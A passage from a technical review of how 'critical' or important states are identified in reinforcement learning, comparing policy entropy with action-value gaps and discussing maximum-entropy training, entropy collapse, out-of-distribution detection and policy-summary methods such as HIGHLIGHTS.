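In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) selected states by entropy, but only as a baseline for their own method. They wanted to help people predict how an agent would behave if its starting position changed. People watched ten videos of an agent in a small grid world with four connected rooms, then answered questions about what it would do when it started in a different room.

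Some people saw videos of random runs. Others saw the runs containing the ten states with the lowest entropy, which Frost and colleagues called critical states. The rest saw runs in which a separate program had first moved the agent to an unfamiliar part of the world. One task was to pick the agent's real behaviour from three videos, and the other was to predict whether the agent would reach its goal.

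| Videos shown | Picked the right behaviour | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 63% |
| Runs with the lowest-entropy states | 15% | 64% |
| Runs from new places | 36% | 69% |

Guessing would give about 33 per cent in the first task. Both the random and the low-entropy videos therefore misled people, apparently because the agent did well in the room they watched and badly in the room they had to judge. In the second task, the differences were not statistically significant.

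These results are weak evidence about whether low entropy marks importance. Each group in the first task had only ten people, and neither the random nor the low-entropy videos ever showed the room in question, so no rule for choosing among those videos could have helped much. Frost and colleagues also point out that a well-trained agent that always starts in the same room may take almost the same path every time. Its entropy would then be close to zero along the whole path, and tiny differences would decide which ten states had the lowest entropy.

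### One formula, two opposite readings

In later work, the definition changed as researchers adapted it, sometimes without any sign that they had noticed. The clearest case is Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*. They explain a reward function by showing people two short stretches of behaviour that start from the same state, together with the average reward for each. To choose good pairs, they score them on six criteria, one of which is the importance of the starting state. They want to start in critical states, where the policy strongly favours some actions over others, and so they maximise what they call the policy's negative entropy:

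$$-\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_0)\,\log \pi(a \mid s_0)$$

But this is the formula for entropy itself. The logarithms of probabilities are negative or zero, so the leading minus sign makes the total positive or zero. Negative entropy would have no minus sign. Maximising the formula as printed selects the states in which the policy is least decided, the opposite of what the text describes. In the traffic light example, red ranks first under the printed formula, with 1.10, but last under negative entropy, with −1.10.

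The appendix repeats the formula, attributes it to Huang and colleagues and to Frost and colleagues, and adds that the method selects pairs that score high on it. The version that Wehner and colleagues presented at a workshop on AI ethics has the same formula under the same name. The experiments may still have used the right sign, since a program can be correct where its description is not, but the text doesn't show whether they did.

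This uncertainty matters because two of Wehner and colleagues' results bear on whether entropy is related to importance. In one experiment, they generated explanations with thirty different sets of weights for the six criteria and trained a neural network, standing in for a human reader, to predict rewards from them. Giving more weight to state importance was associated with moderately better predictions. In another experiment, pairs starting in states with high importance scores also tended to differ more in reward. Both results support low entropy as a sign of importance if the program computed negative entropy, but high entropy if it computed the printed formula.

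The policy whose entropy Wehner and colleagues measured may not have met the conditions for the argument. They list a reward for entropy among the training settings for the policy that produced their demonstrations, but not among those for the policy they measured.

### Scores in place of action values

*Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) adapts Huang and colleagues' value-based definition, which subtracts the average action value from the highest. It replaces the action values with logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. Logits are another way of writing the action distribution, so the result measures decisiveness, even though the formula looks like one for importance.

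The traffic-light agent's logits are finite only if it gives every action a nonzero probability. If each action it avoids gets 1 per cent, the logit difference is 3.4 on both yellow and green, and 0.9 on red. Ranking the states by low entropy gives the same order.

The agents in the study set climate policy in a simple model of the world economy. Each year, an agent can change nothing, halve economic growth, make renewable energy cheaper, or do both. An episode fails if carbon in the atmosphere rises too high or economic output falls too low. Rudd-Jones and colleagues included a small reward for entropy in training because they accepted that nearly every state might look critical without one. They then mapped the logit difference along 1,000 simulated paths instead of choosing a threshold.

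In a simulation with two cooperating agents, one agent's logit difference was high at the beginning and end and lowest in the middle, when the agent passed close to the limit on economic output. By this measure, the state near the limit was the least critical. That could be correct if every available action kept the agent safe, but the agent might instead have had several safe actions and one that would take it across the limit. It is impossible to tell which from the logits, and the study did not try other actions to check.

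The second agent had the same reward function and a similar score early on, but a much lower score near the end, even though it still took the same action consistently. Rudd-Jones and colleagues conclude that the logit difference should be examined alongside the actions. They also doubt whether such maps make a policy easier to understand or measure its uncertainty correctly. The difference between the two agents gives some reason for doubt, since both were heading for the same goal for the same reward, and it is not obvious why the final choices should matter much more for one than for the other.

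In a more recent summary, Gross and Spieker (2025, *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*) define critical states as those where the choice of action has a large effect on the total reward. They suggest finding these states by taking the difference between the highest and lowest scores that the policy network assigns to the actions, but leave it unclear which kind of score they mean. Earlier in the paper, they explain that such networks output action values, in which case the difference does measure importance. If the network outputs logits, the difference would measure decisiveness instead.

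### When an agent "unlearns" which states are critical

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues, in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), make the opposite substitution. They define critical states as those where the choice of action strongly affects the outcome or, "in other words," those where the agent strongly prefers certain actions. But they measure criticality by the variance of the action values, without using the agent's action probabilities. Their results suggest that the two descriptions are not equivalent.

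Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues trained DQN agents to cross a maze with a narrow gap between two cliffs. The gap is 0.3 units high and each step is 0.5 units long, so a step up or down inside it always ends in a cliff, with a reward of −1. Reaching the goal earns +10. Five agents followed a fixed schedule for reducing the share of random actions during training. Their variance at first marked out the gap as critical, but by the end of 2,000 episodes it no longer did, a change the researchers call "unlearning" criticality. The agents' rewards levelled off at about 1,200 episodes and stayed high.

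The gap was no safer than before. If anything, a wrong step there should lose an agent more reward as it gets better at reaching the goal. The change was therefore probably in the network's value estimates for actions the agent had stopped taking. A DQN agent is greedy outside training, so its entropy was zero before and after. It kept preferring the right action, but its action values no longer showed that the others were dangerous.

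Five other agents reduced their random actions only when their average reward improved, and these kept a high variance in the gap. Both groups performed about equally well and visited the gap about 6,000 times per agent. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute the difference to more varied experience, but this does not fit their data well. They had expected agents to need experience of wrong actions in critical states, yet the agents that lost the high variance had stepped up or down into the cliffs more often. The agents that kept it mostly moved left and right, so they survived and explored for longer.

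A highway simulation gave similar results. With the fixed schedule, the variance in four dangerous traffic situations rose for roughly the first 1,000 episodes and then fell, while performance kept improving. With the adaptive schedule, the variance fell in only one of the four. The researchers caution that a high variance may reflect a network's uncertainty about its estimates rather than real differences between actions. They plan to study agents trained with entropy-based methods next, including Soft Actor-Critic, which Huang and colleagues used for their driving policies.

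## When a policy's entropy tracks importance, and what stops it

Huang and colleagues relied on maximum-entropy training to make their policies act at random wherever the choice of action has little effect. In the ideal case, this training links an agent's action probabilities to its action values by an exact formula. The formula shows when low entropy is a good sign of importance, and how it can fail to be one even when training has gone perfectly.

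### The favourable case

Maximum-entropy training adds a bonus to the reward at every step, equal to the entropy of the action distribution multiplied by a temperature $\alpha$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big( r_{t+1} + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \big)\right]$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. At $\alpha = 0.1$, one nat of entropy counts as much as 0.1 points of reward.

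Take a single state and treat its action values as given. The agent then wants the probabilities that maximise the average action value plus $\alpha$ times the entropy. Some algebra turns that quantity into

$$\alpha \ln Z(s) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ is the sum of $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$ over all actions. The agent can't change the first term. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, a softmax of the action values, and the most the agent can get from the state is $\alpha \ln Z(s)$, known as the state's soft value.

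With two actions, the formula reduces to a simple rule for the odds:

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi^*(a_2 \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)}{\alpha}$$

| Value gap | Temperature | Gap divided by temperature | Probability of the better action | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.0005 |

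The first two rows have the same temperature. At a fixed temperature, a larger gap always means lower entropy, so sorting two-action states by entropy also sorts them by importance. The last two rows have the same entropy although one gap is ten times the other, so telling them apart requires knowing the temperature.

### What the inference needs

The first requirement is a known temperature that applies in every state. Many current algorithms adjust the temperature during training. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the designer sets a target entropy and the algorithm raises the temperature when the policy's entropy is below the target and lowers it when it is above. The average entropy of the finished policy then mostly reflects the target. Zhan and colleagues object that such a target treats every situation as needing the same amount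 of randomness. If a policy met the target in each state, its entropy would be the same everywhere and would contain no information about importance. In practice, the algorithm uses one temperature for all states, and the entropy still varies between them.

Users may also change the entropy after training. Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, trained 40 agents on eight Atari games and ran each with eleven rules for turning its scores into actions, from fully deterministic to nearly random. The deterministic rule earned the most reward in three games, and rules with low to moderate entropy did best in the other five. Anyone who measures a deployed agent's entropy therefore has to know which rule it uses.

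Training must also have converged. In a state the agent has rarely visited, the action distribution may still be close to its initial one, in which case high entropy reflects only a lack of training.

Finally, the states need comparable sets of actions. Suppose that in two states the best action is better than every alternative by five times the temperature, so the gap between the best and worst action is the same in both. The entropy is 0.04 nats if a state has one alternative and 2.53 nats if it has a hundred, because their small probabilities add up.

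Entropy can also fail to track importance when every state has the same number of actions. At a temperature of 0.1, a maximum-entropy agent at the traffic light would split its probability almost evenly among the best actions, so its entropy would again be much higher on red (1.10 nats) than on green (0.0015 nats).

The probabilities preserve more information than the entropy does. Multiplying the temperature by the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest probability gives the value gap, which is 0 on yellow and 1 on both green and red. But this works only if the tiny probabilities are accurate. The agent goes up on red about once in 66,000 times, so a neural network trained on experience will have had little chance to learn that probability accurately.

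### Action values that include future entropy

There is a further complication in the action values. The softmax uses soft action values, which include the entropy bonuses the agent expects to collect later. By Zhan and colleagues' definition, a soft action value is the ordinary action value plus a second term for entropy:

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\gamma H_1 + \gamma^2 H_2 + \dots\right]$$

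Here $H_k$ is the entropy of the action distribution $k$ steps after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The sum excludes the current step's entropy because the agent accounts for it when choosing its action probabilities. Two soft values can therefore differ because of reward, because of how randomly the agent will be able to act later, or both.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lead to the same reward in the same number of steps. The left door opens onto a corridor with only one possible move at each step. The right door opens onto a room where, for five steps, the agent can make any of four equally good moves. Without discounting, the right door is worth more by $5\alpha \ln 4$. Dividing by the temperature $\alpha$ leaves $5 \ln 4$, so the odds in favour of the right door are $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1, at any temperature. The policy's entropy at the doors is about 0.008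 nats, low enough to suggest a critical state, even though both doors lead to the same reward.

### A decisive choice that looks like indifference

The opposite error is more dangerous. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a toy problem, with a temperature of 1, in which future entropy hides an important choice. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state, and any other number takes it to a bad one. It then picks a second number. In the good state, a number within 0.1 of zero earns +1 and any other number earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

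The ideal maximum-entropy policy is easy to work out. In the good state, it spreads its probability evenly over the safe interval, which is 0.2 wide, and almost never leaves it. In the bad state, it spreads its probability over the whole range, which is 2 wide. For an even spread over an interval, the entropy is the logarithm of the width, so it is negative if the width is below 1. Leaving out discounting, the soft values are:

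| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | −1 |
| Entropy in nats | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Soft value | −0.61 | −0.31 |

The good state is better by 2 points of reward, but the bad state allows 2.30 nats more entropy, which outweighs the reward at a temperature of 1. The odds of choosing the bad state are $e^{0.30}$, or about 1.35 to 1, so the ideal policy picks the wrong side about 57 per cent of the time. The policy's average reward is −0.15, whereas always choosing the good state would earn 1. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues calculate −0.603 and −0.304 for the two sides, which are the table's values multiplied by their discount factor of 0.99.

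The first choice is worth 2 points, since the same policy earns almost exactly 1 from the good state and −1 from the bad one. But the entropy of that choice is 0.68 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69. From the action distribution alone, the agent would seem nearly indifferent between the two sides, and the choice would seem unimportant. The entropy is also 0.69 in the bad state, where the agent's actions make no difference.

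This calculation describes the best possible maximum-entropy policy, so more training would not help. Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent on the problem with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm. The trained policy clearly favoured the wrong half of the range, whereas the ideal policy splits its probability almost evenly between the two halves. They differ because the agent could only use a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, squashed to fit the permitted range, and a single bell curve can't spread 43 per cent of its probability evenly over one half and 57 per cent over the other. The curve's centre settled in the middle of the wrong half, and almost every run ended with the reward of −1.

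For the trained policy, Zhang and colleagues report soft values of −1.696 on the good side and −0.485 on the bad side. The good side's value is lower than the ideal −0.603 largely because the bell curve has to be very narrow to stay within the safe interval. Recalculating from their published means and standard deviations gives about −1.19 and −0.31, so the published gap looks too wide, but the bad side has the higher value in both cases.

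Lowering the temperature makes the agent more likely to choose the good side. The odds in favour of that side are $e^{2/\alpha}/10$, so its probability is 85 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and 99.95 per cent at 0.2. But Zhang and colleagues prove that a similar problem exists for every temperature. At 0.2, the agent still prefers the bad side if it pays more than about 0.54 instead of −1. The agent then loses less by choosing it, so a low temperature does limit the damage here, but in longer tasks the entropy bonuses can add up over many steps, as they did behind the right door.

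Their main theorem is more general. They take any decision problem with continuous actions, pick a state and insert an extra step after it. Some actions in the extra step take the agent on to where it was going, and the rest end the episode. By adjusting the widths of these two sets of actions and the reward for ending, they can make the ideal maximum-entropy policy follow any distribution in the chosen state, without changing the policy that maximises return. So the entropy there can be high or low while the best action stays the same. These cases are constructed, and the theorem doesn't show how often something similar happens in real tasks.

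### Evidence from vehicles and quadrotors

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in simulated control tasks by comparing SAC with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which they ran without an entropy bonus. PPO did better at keeping a fast vehicle on a path, flying a quadrotor along a line, and walking with a four-legged robot, while SAC did better on three other tasks. SAC learned to fly the quadrotor in a less realistic simulation, where two of the rotors were switched off to make the aircraft more stable. When SAC had to control all four rotors, it always failed, though PPO could succeed.

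To find out why, they trained a second set of action values on SAC's own experience, without entropy bonuses, and compared these plain values with SAC's soft values at moments when the right action was critical. In one moment, the vehicle was about to leave its path. The plain values were high only in a small region, for actions that braked and steered back towards the path, as PPO did. The soft values were high over a broad region, and SAC chose an action near its centre, which took the vehicle further off course. In a similar moment, the quadrotor needed more thrust from its back rotor. The plain values favoured this and PPO did it, but SAC's soft values favoured too little thrust to keep the aircraft up.

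PPO and SAC differ in many ways besides entropy, so the comparison is inconclusive. A modified version of SAC provides better evidence. It learned both sets of values and switched to the plain ones wherever the two differed greatly. This mostly corrected SAC's mistakes in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. Automatically tuning a single temperature helped in some of the difficult tasks, but SAC still didn't overtake PPO. Zhang and colleagues do not offer the modified version as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two sets of values across all actions is unrealistic when there are many action dimensions.

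These experiments show that entropy bonuses can distort an agent's preferences in the states where precision matters. They don't measure how closely entropy followed importance over a whole run, and the bonuses were sometimes useful. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop, the bonuses led SAC to lean forward when its plain values favoured a more stable pose. Leaning forward was riskier, but it helped later in training.

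### Actions with different names and the same effect

Entropy also depends on how the designer has divided the agent's behaviour into actions. Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability among four actions, three of which have the same effect. Its entropy is 1.39 nats over the four actions, but 0.56 nats over the two possible effects, which have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) point out that duplicate actions also distort maximum-entropy training. The entropy bonus rewards an even spread over actions, even when several have the same effect, so an effect produced by three actions gets three times the probability of an equally good effect produced by one. At a temperature of 0.1, the effect with three actions could have a value 0.11 lower and still be just as likely.

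Their remedy is to measure the entropy of the next state instead. For each action, they add up the probabilities of all other actions that lead to the same next state, and they call the sum $\eta(s,a)$. They then replace the usual entropy term $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ with

$$-\ln\big(\pi(a \mid s) + \eta(s,a)\big)$$

In the example, this gives 0.56. To find duplicates without a full model of the environment, they train a network to predict the agent's action from the states before and after it. Actions that could have produced the same change count as duplicates. One of their tests was a grid of four rooms with the goal at the top left and several copies of the action "right". In this grid, an agent that gives every action name equal probability drifts to the right, away from the goal.

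However, merging actions by their next state alone can hide a state's importance. At the traffic light, the next light is random whatever the agent does, so all four actions count as duplicates on green and red as well as on yellow. Green and red are important because the actions earn different rewards there, so the merging must take reward into account too.

### Continuous actions

For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the sum in the entropy formula becomes an integral over a probability density. The result still measures spread, but unlike discrete entropy, it can fall below zero without limit as the distribution narrows, and it depends on the units. A policy that steers evenly between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right has an entropy of ln 20, or 3.00 nats, if we measure the angle in degrees, and −1.05 nats if we measure it in radians. A fixed entropy threshold for critical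 states could therefore include a state under one choice of units and exclude it under the other.

If actions are measured in the same units in every state, changing those units shifts all the entropies by the same amount and doesn't change how the states rank. Ranking states by entropy can still be misleading if actions have different effects in different states, as with the clipped steering commands that Huang and colleagues warned about.

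According to Zhan and colleagues, the default entropy target for automatic temperature tuning is usually minus the number of action dimensions. For a single steering command between −1 and 1, the target is −1 nat, which corresponds to an even spread over about 18 per cent of the range. For a robot with eight joints, it is −8. Zhan and colleagues replace this single-step target with an entropy budget for the whole run, so that the agent can be more random in some states than in others. They gave robots that fall over easily a much smaller budget. Their method also learns separate action values for reward and entropy instead of combining them.

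A robot's actions can also have high variance but low entropy, for example when it passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, very precisely each time. The distance between the two routes increases the variance but does not affect the entropy. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses an entropy score for this reason, to avoid raising an alarm each time a robot commits to one of several good routes. Taricco notes that calculating the entropy may require approximations for some newer policies, including diffusion policies, which build an action by gradually removing noise.

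### How training lowers entropy

Without an entropy bonus, action probabilities track action values even less closely, and the training algorithm strongly affects how decisive the policy becomes. Most recent evidence comes from language models, because their developers watch for entropy collapse, a rapid loss of entropy that leaves the model with little variety to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps.

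Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show that the change in entropy depends on whether the actions that do better than average are already likely under the policy. For example, the distribution 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94 nats. If training raises the probability of the most likely action to 0.8, the entropy falls to 0.72. If it raises one of the others to 0.2, the entropy rises to 1.05. Both changes could improve the policy by the same amount. If a model starts out giving good actions high probability, training will mostly reinforce them, so its entropy will fall.

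Details of the algorithm also affect how fast entropy falls. PPO and similar algorithms reuse each batch of experience for several updates, which tends to amplify the loss of entropy. They also use clipping, which stops an update from pushing an action's probability too far from its old value. (This is unrelated to the clipping of steering commands.) The algorithm DAPO lets probabilities rise by 28 per cent before clipping but fall by only 20 per cent, and Petrenko and colleagues find that this keeps entropy stable. They also trace part of the loss of entropy to rounding. When the software stores the logarithms of probabilities in a common 16-bit format, increases appear slightly larger than they are and reach the clipping limit too early.

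Training on random rewards provides the clearest example of decisiveness without importance. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) rewarded language models at random. No choice of word could affect the expected reward, so every state had an importance of zero. Entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models with the usual clipping limits of 20 per cent in both directions.

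Clipping explains this result. The upper limit never affects a word with a probability of 0.9, because a 20 per cent increase would take the probability above 1. A rare word reaches the limit quickly and loses the rest of its increase. The lower limit has the opposite effect, because it protects rare words from large decreases, but the upper limit had more influence in these experiments. When Park and colleagues started from an untrained model, whose distribution was close to uniform, the entropy stayed roughly constant. The training therefore strengthened preferences the models already had, without evidence that those preferences were good.

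Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also find that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards, but that lower entropy is not enough to improve a model's performance. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, distinguishes a policy that has converged from one that has collapsed. Its training procedure treats a sustained drop in entropy as a collapse only if the reward has also stopped improving. A single entropy value from the finished model could come from either a converged or a collapsed policy.

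Comparing different policies in the same states gives a more direct test. *ENVS* (2026) does this for agents that operate graphical computer interfaces, using 54 states held out of training. Reinforcement learning lowered the policy's average entropy relative to the starting model, while supervised learning raised it. A state's importance can shift a little between policies, because an action's value depends on what the agent does next, but the screens and tasks were the same.

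The point at which training stops can also matter. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text world and on a simulated shopping site. Entropy fell at first as the agents learned to write valid commands, then repeatedly rose sharply and fell again. They attribute the rises to the model representing successful and failed attempts very similarly, so training against the failures also makes the successes less likely. During the rises, the agents repeated sentences and chose product features that weren't on the page. An entropy threshold set on one saved version of such an agent might select quite different states in one saved slightly later.

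The first fall in entropy may well reflect importance, since an invalid command can ruin an attempt. The later cycles reflect the training process more than the tasks, which stayed the same throughout.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A policy's entropy is also hard to interpret in situations the policy did not encounter in training. Huang and colleagues advise taking control when a robot's policy has high entropy in a critical state, which would work well if entropy were always high in unfamiliar situations. Arguably it should be, since training lowers entropy in the states an agent visits, and states it has never visited should keep their initial high entropy.

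Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, tested this with CoinRun, a platform game that can generate any number of levels. They trained 40 agents with PPO, each on four levels, and kept the eight that reached the maximum return. They measured how well entropy separated states in the training levels from states in new ones, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen new state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5.

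| Method | Median score over eight agents |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the policy after its first update | 0.74 |
| Entropy of the fully trained policy | 0.63 |
| Three methods that do not use the policy | 0.65, 0.65 and 0.69 |

For the fully trained policies, which are the ones people would deploy, the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.76, which Sedlmeier and colleagues call "not reliable". They present the method as a success based on the first row. But after one update, a policy has hardly begun to learn, so its entropy can't have fallen much in the familiar states. The result that most favours the method therefore doesn't support the argument behind it. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general visual features, which distinguish the levels well, and later concentrates on features that matter for playing.

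The test may also understate how useful entropy is. A new level contains many of the same obstacles as the old ones, and an agent that has learned to jump over them has good reason to be decisive. Sedlmeier and colleagues list this problem as an open question. Separating new states that the agent can handle from those it can't would be useful, but their scores count both as unfamiliar.

A policy may also have low entropy in some unfamiliar states. A softmax depends on the differences between a network's scores, and an unusual input can make these differences larger. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the temperature. If the scores are 1.95, 0, 0 and 0, doubling them raises the top action's probability from 70 to 94 per cent, whether or not the network has learned anything about the input. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) note in *OOD-RL-Bench* that image classifiers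 can be highly confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) reports overconfident policies from reinforcement learning methods that fail to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar conditions.

Researchers who need to detect unfamiliar conditions often use signals other than policy entropy. Mittag and colleagues compare eight detectors, none based on entropy, and most look for unusual states or for changes in how the environment responds to actions. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of estimating uncertainty and got the best results from ensembles, groups of separately trained networks. If the networks disagree about an input, it is probably unfamiliar. A single policy's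 entropy can't reveal this disagreement, because each policy may be decisive about a different action.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* combines the two kinds of signal by checking for a run of unfamiliar observations and, separately, for high entropy in the robot's planned actions. The first check can catch a robot that is confident in an unfamiliar situation, and the second can catch uncertainty even when the situation is familiar. Neither check measures how much the outcome depends on the robot's next action.

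## Measuring importance from action values

Anyone with access to an agent's action values can measure importance without using the action probabilities. Researchers subtract the worst value in a state from the best, compare the best value with the average or the second-best, or calculate the variance of all the values. These measures all give zero when every action has the same value, but they can differ widely in other states.

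### Four formulas

In the table, $\bar{Q}$ is the plain average of the action values in a state with $n$ actions. The last three columns show the results of each formula for the traffic light.

| Measure | Formula | Question | Yellow | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | $\max_a Q - \min_a Q$ | How much could the worst action cost? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best minus mean | $\max_a Q - \bar{Q}$ | How much would a random action cost on average? | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
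| Best minus second-best | $Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{second}}$ | How much would the next-best action cost? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Variance | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_a (Q - \bar{Q})^2$ | How widely do the results of random actions differ? | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

On green, one action is a point better than the other three, while on red, one is a point worse. Best minus worst and the variance are the same for both lights, because they don't depend on whether the one different action is better or worse. Best minus mean, which Huang and colleagues used for agents with action values, is three times as high on green as on red, because a random choice misses the reward on green three times out of four but incurs the penalty on red only once in four.

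Best minus second-best gives red the same score as yellow, even though the choice matters on red. When several actions are safe and one is fatal, the two best actions are both safe, so the difference between them is zero no matter how bad the fatal one is. If going up on red lost 1,000 points instead of one, best minus worst would rise to 1,000 and best minus mean to 250, but best minus second-best would still be zero.

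Similarly, looking for low entropy fails to identify red as important, because a softmax policy splits its probability across the top actions when their values tie. The gap between the best and second-best action values is therefore close to a measure of how decisive such a policy should be.

Measuring importance from action values works well where one action is right and all the others are bad. Spielberg and Azaria describe a lifeguard agent that can throw a life ring to different parts of a pool. When nobody is in trouble, a needless throw does very little harm. When someone is struggling, throwing the ring to the wrong place or doing nothing may be catastrophic, and the state would count as important under all four measures.

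### Choosing clips for a summary

The difference between the best and worst action values was first useful in research where one program teaches another. Clouse (1996) studied students that decide when to ask for advice. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) instead let the teacher decide when to suggest an action, up to a limited number of times. They found that the effect of a given amount of advice can depend on when the student receives it. A teacher with limited advice to give therefore has a reason to look for the states where a mistake would do serious harm.

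Amir and Amir took the measure from this work and used it to decide what to show a human viewer. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, builds a summary while the agent plays:

1. At each step, it calculates best minus worst from the agent's own action values.
2. If the summary has fewer than five clips, it adds the current state. If the summary is full, it adds the state only if its score beats the lowest score in the summary, and drops the clip with that lowest score.
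3. It lets the agent play ten more steps and saves the last 40 states as a clip, so that viewers see what led up to the important state and what followed.
4. After adding a state, it skips the next 50 states to keep the clips from overlapping.

Because of the skipping rule, the algorithm may add an early state and then ignore more important ones just after it, for example when a ghost is closing in on Pac-Man and the importance rises with every step. The clip's ten extra steps will probably still show the critical moment, but its recorded score will be too low, so a later state can replace it more easily.

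A summary can also end up with five nearly identical clips if the most important moments in a game all look alike. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV finds the clip whose important state is most similar to the current state and replaces that clip if the current state has a higher score. A moderately important state can stay in the summary as long as no similar state has a higher score.

Amir and Amir tested the variant with 48 people, using the same method as in their first experiment. The three Pac-Man agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average, and participants earned a ten-cent bonus each time they picked the better of two. For the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, the odds of a correct choice were about four times as high with the diverse summaries as with the basic ones (p = 0.007). For the other two pairs, the difference between diverse and basic summaries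 was not significant. Compared with random clips, the odds over all pairs were about three times as high with basic summaries and about five times as high with diverse ones.

Some participants explained their choice by saying that the weaker agent's summary included a clip of Pac-Man getting caught. That is a good reason to show people states where mistakes have serious consequences. But the experiments did not include summaries based on entropy or on any other value gap, so they don't show that best minus worst finds such states better than other measures. Pac-Man also suits the formula, since the agents had at most four actions to choose from.

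*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared the diverse clips with summaries that a language model wrote from descriptions of the agent's behaviour. Of 192 participants, 75.5 per cent thought the written summary was better for understanding the agent. However, their accuracy in matching a summary to the right agent did not differ significantly between the two formats. Written summaries may be more pleasant to use without helping people learn more about the agent.

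### Why use the second-best action?

*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) summarised Pac-Man agents by subtracting the value of the second-best action, instead of the worst, from that of the best. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) did the same and explained why. The Atari version of the game has nine actions (four straight moves, four diagonal moves and staying still). Pac-Man can't move diagonally, so the game turns each diagonal into a straight move. The agents often ignore the diagonals completely and always give them low values. Subtracting the worst value would then partly measure how low those values happen to be.

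But the low values are probably wrong. If the game turns "up and right" into "right", both actions have the same effect and should have the same value. With accurate values, the best straight move would often tie with a diagonal, and best minus second-best would be zero. The formula seems to work in this game only because the agents have not learned what the diagonals do. It would also fail in the traffic light example if the agent had a second button for going up. Best minus second-best on green would fall from 1 to 0, although choosing correctly would matter just as much.

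Septon and colleagues asked people to work out which rewards an agent cared about most, such as eating ordinary pills or hunting ghosts. In Pac-Man, with 159 participants, clips of important states helped more than clips picked at random (p = 0.002). In a highway simulation, with 127 participants, the choice of clips made no significant difference. They suspect that the highway allows too little variety in how agents behave. But they also measured importance differently in the two games. On the highway they subtracted the worst action value from the best, while in Pac-Man they subtracted the second-best from the best and applied the diversity rule. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the game.

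Some participants also saw a chart of how much each kind of reward contributed to an action's value. The chart helped in both environments. Among participants who had it, the choice of states made no significant difference overall. For identifying an agent's priorities, a breakdown of the action values was more useful than a careful selection of states.

### Using variance to guide exploration

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, began with a different question: how much less uncertain does the return become once the agent has chosen its action? They define a state's importance as

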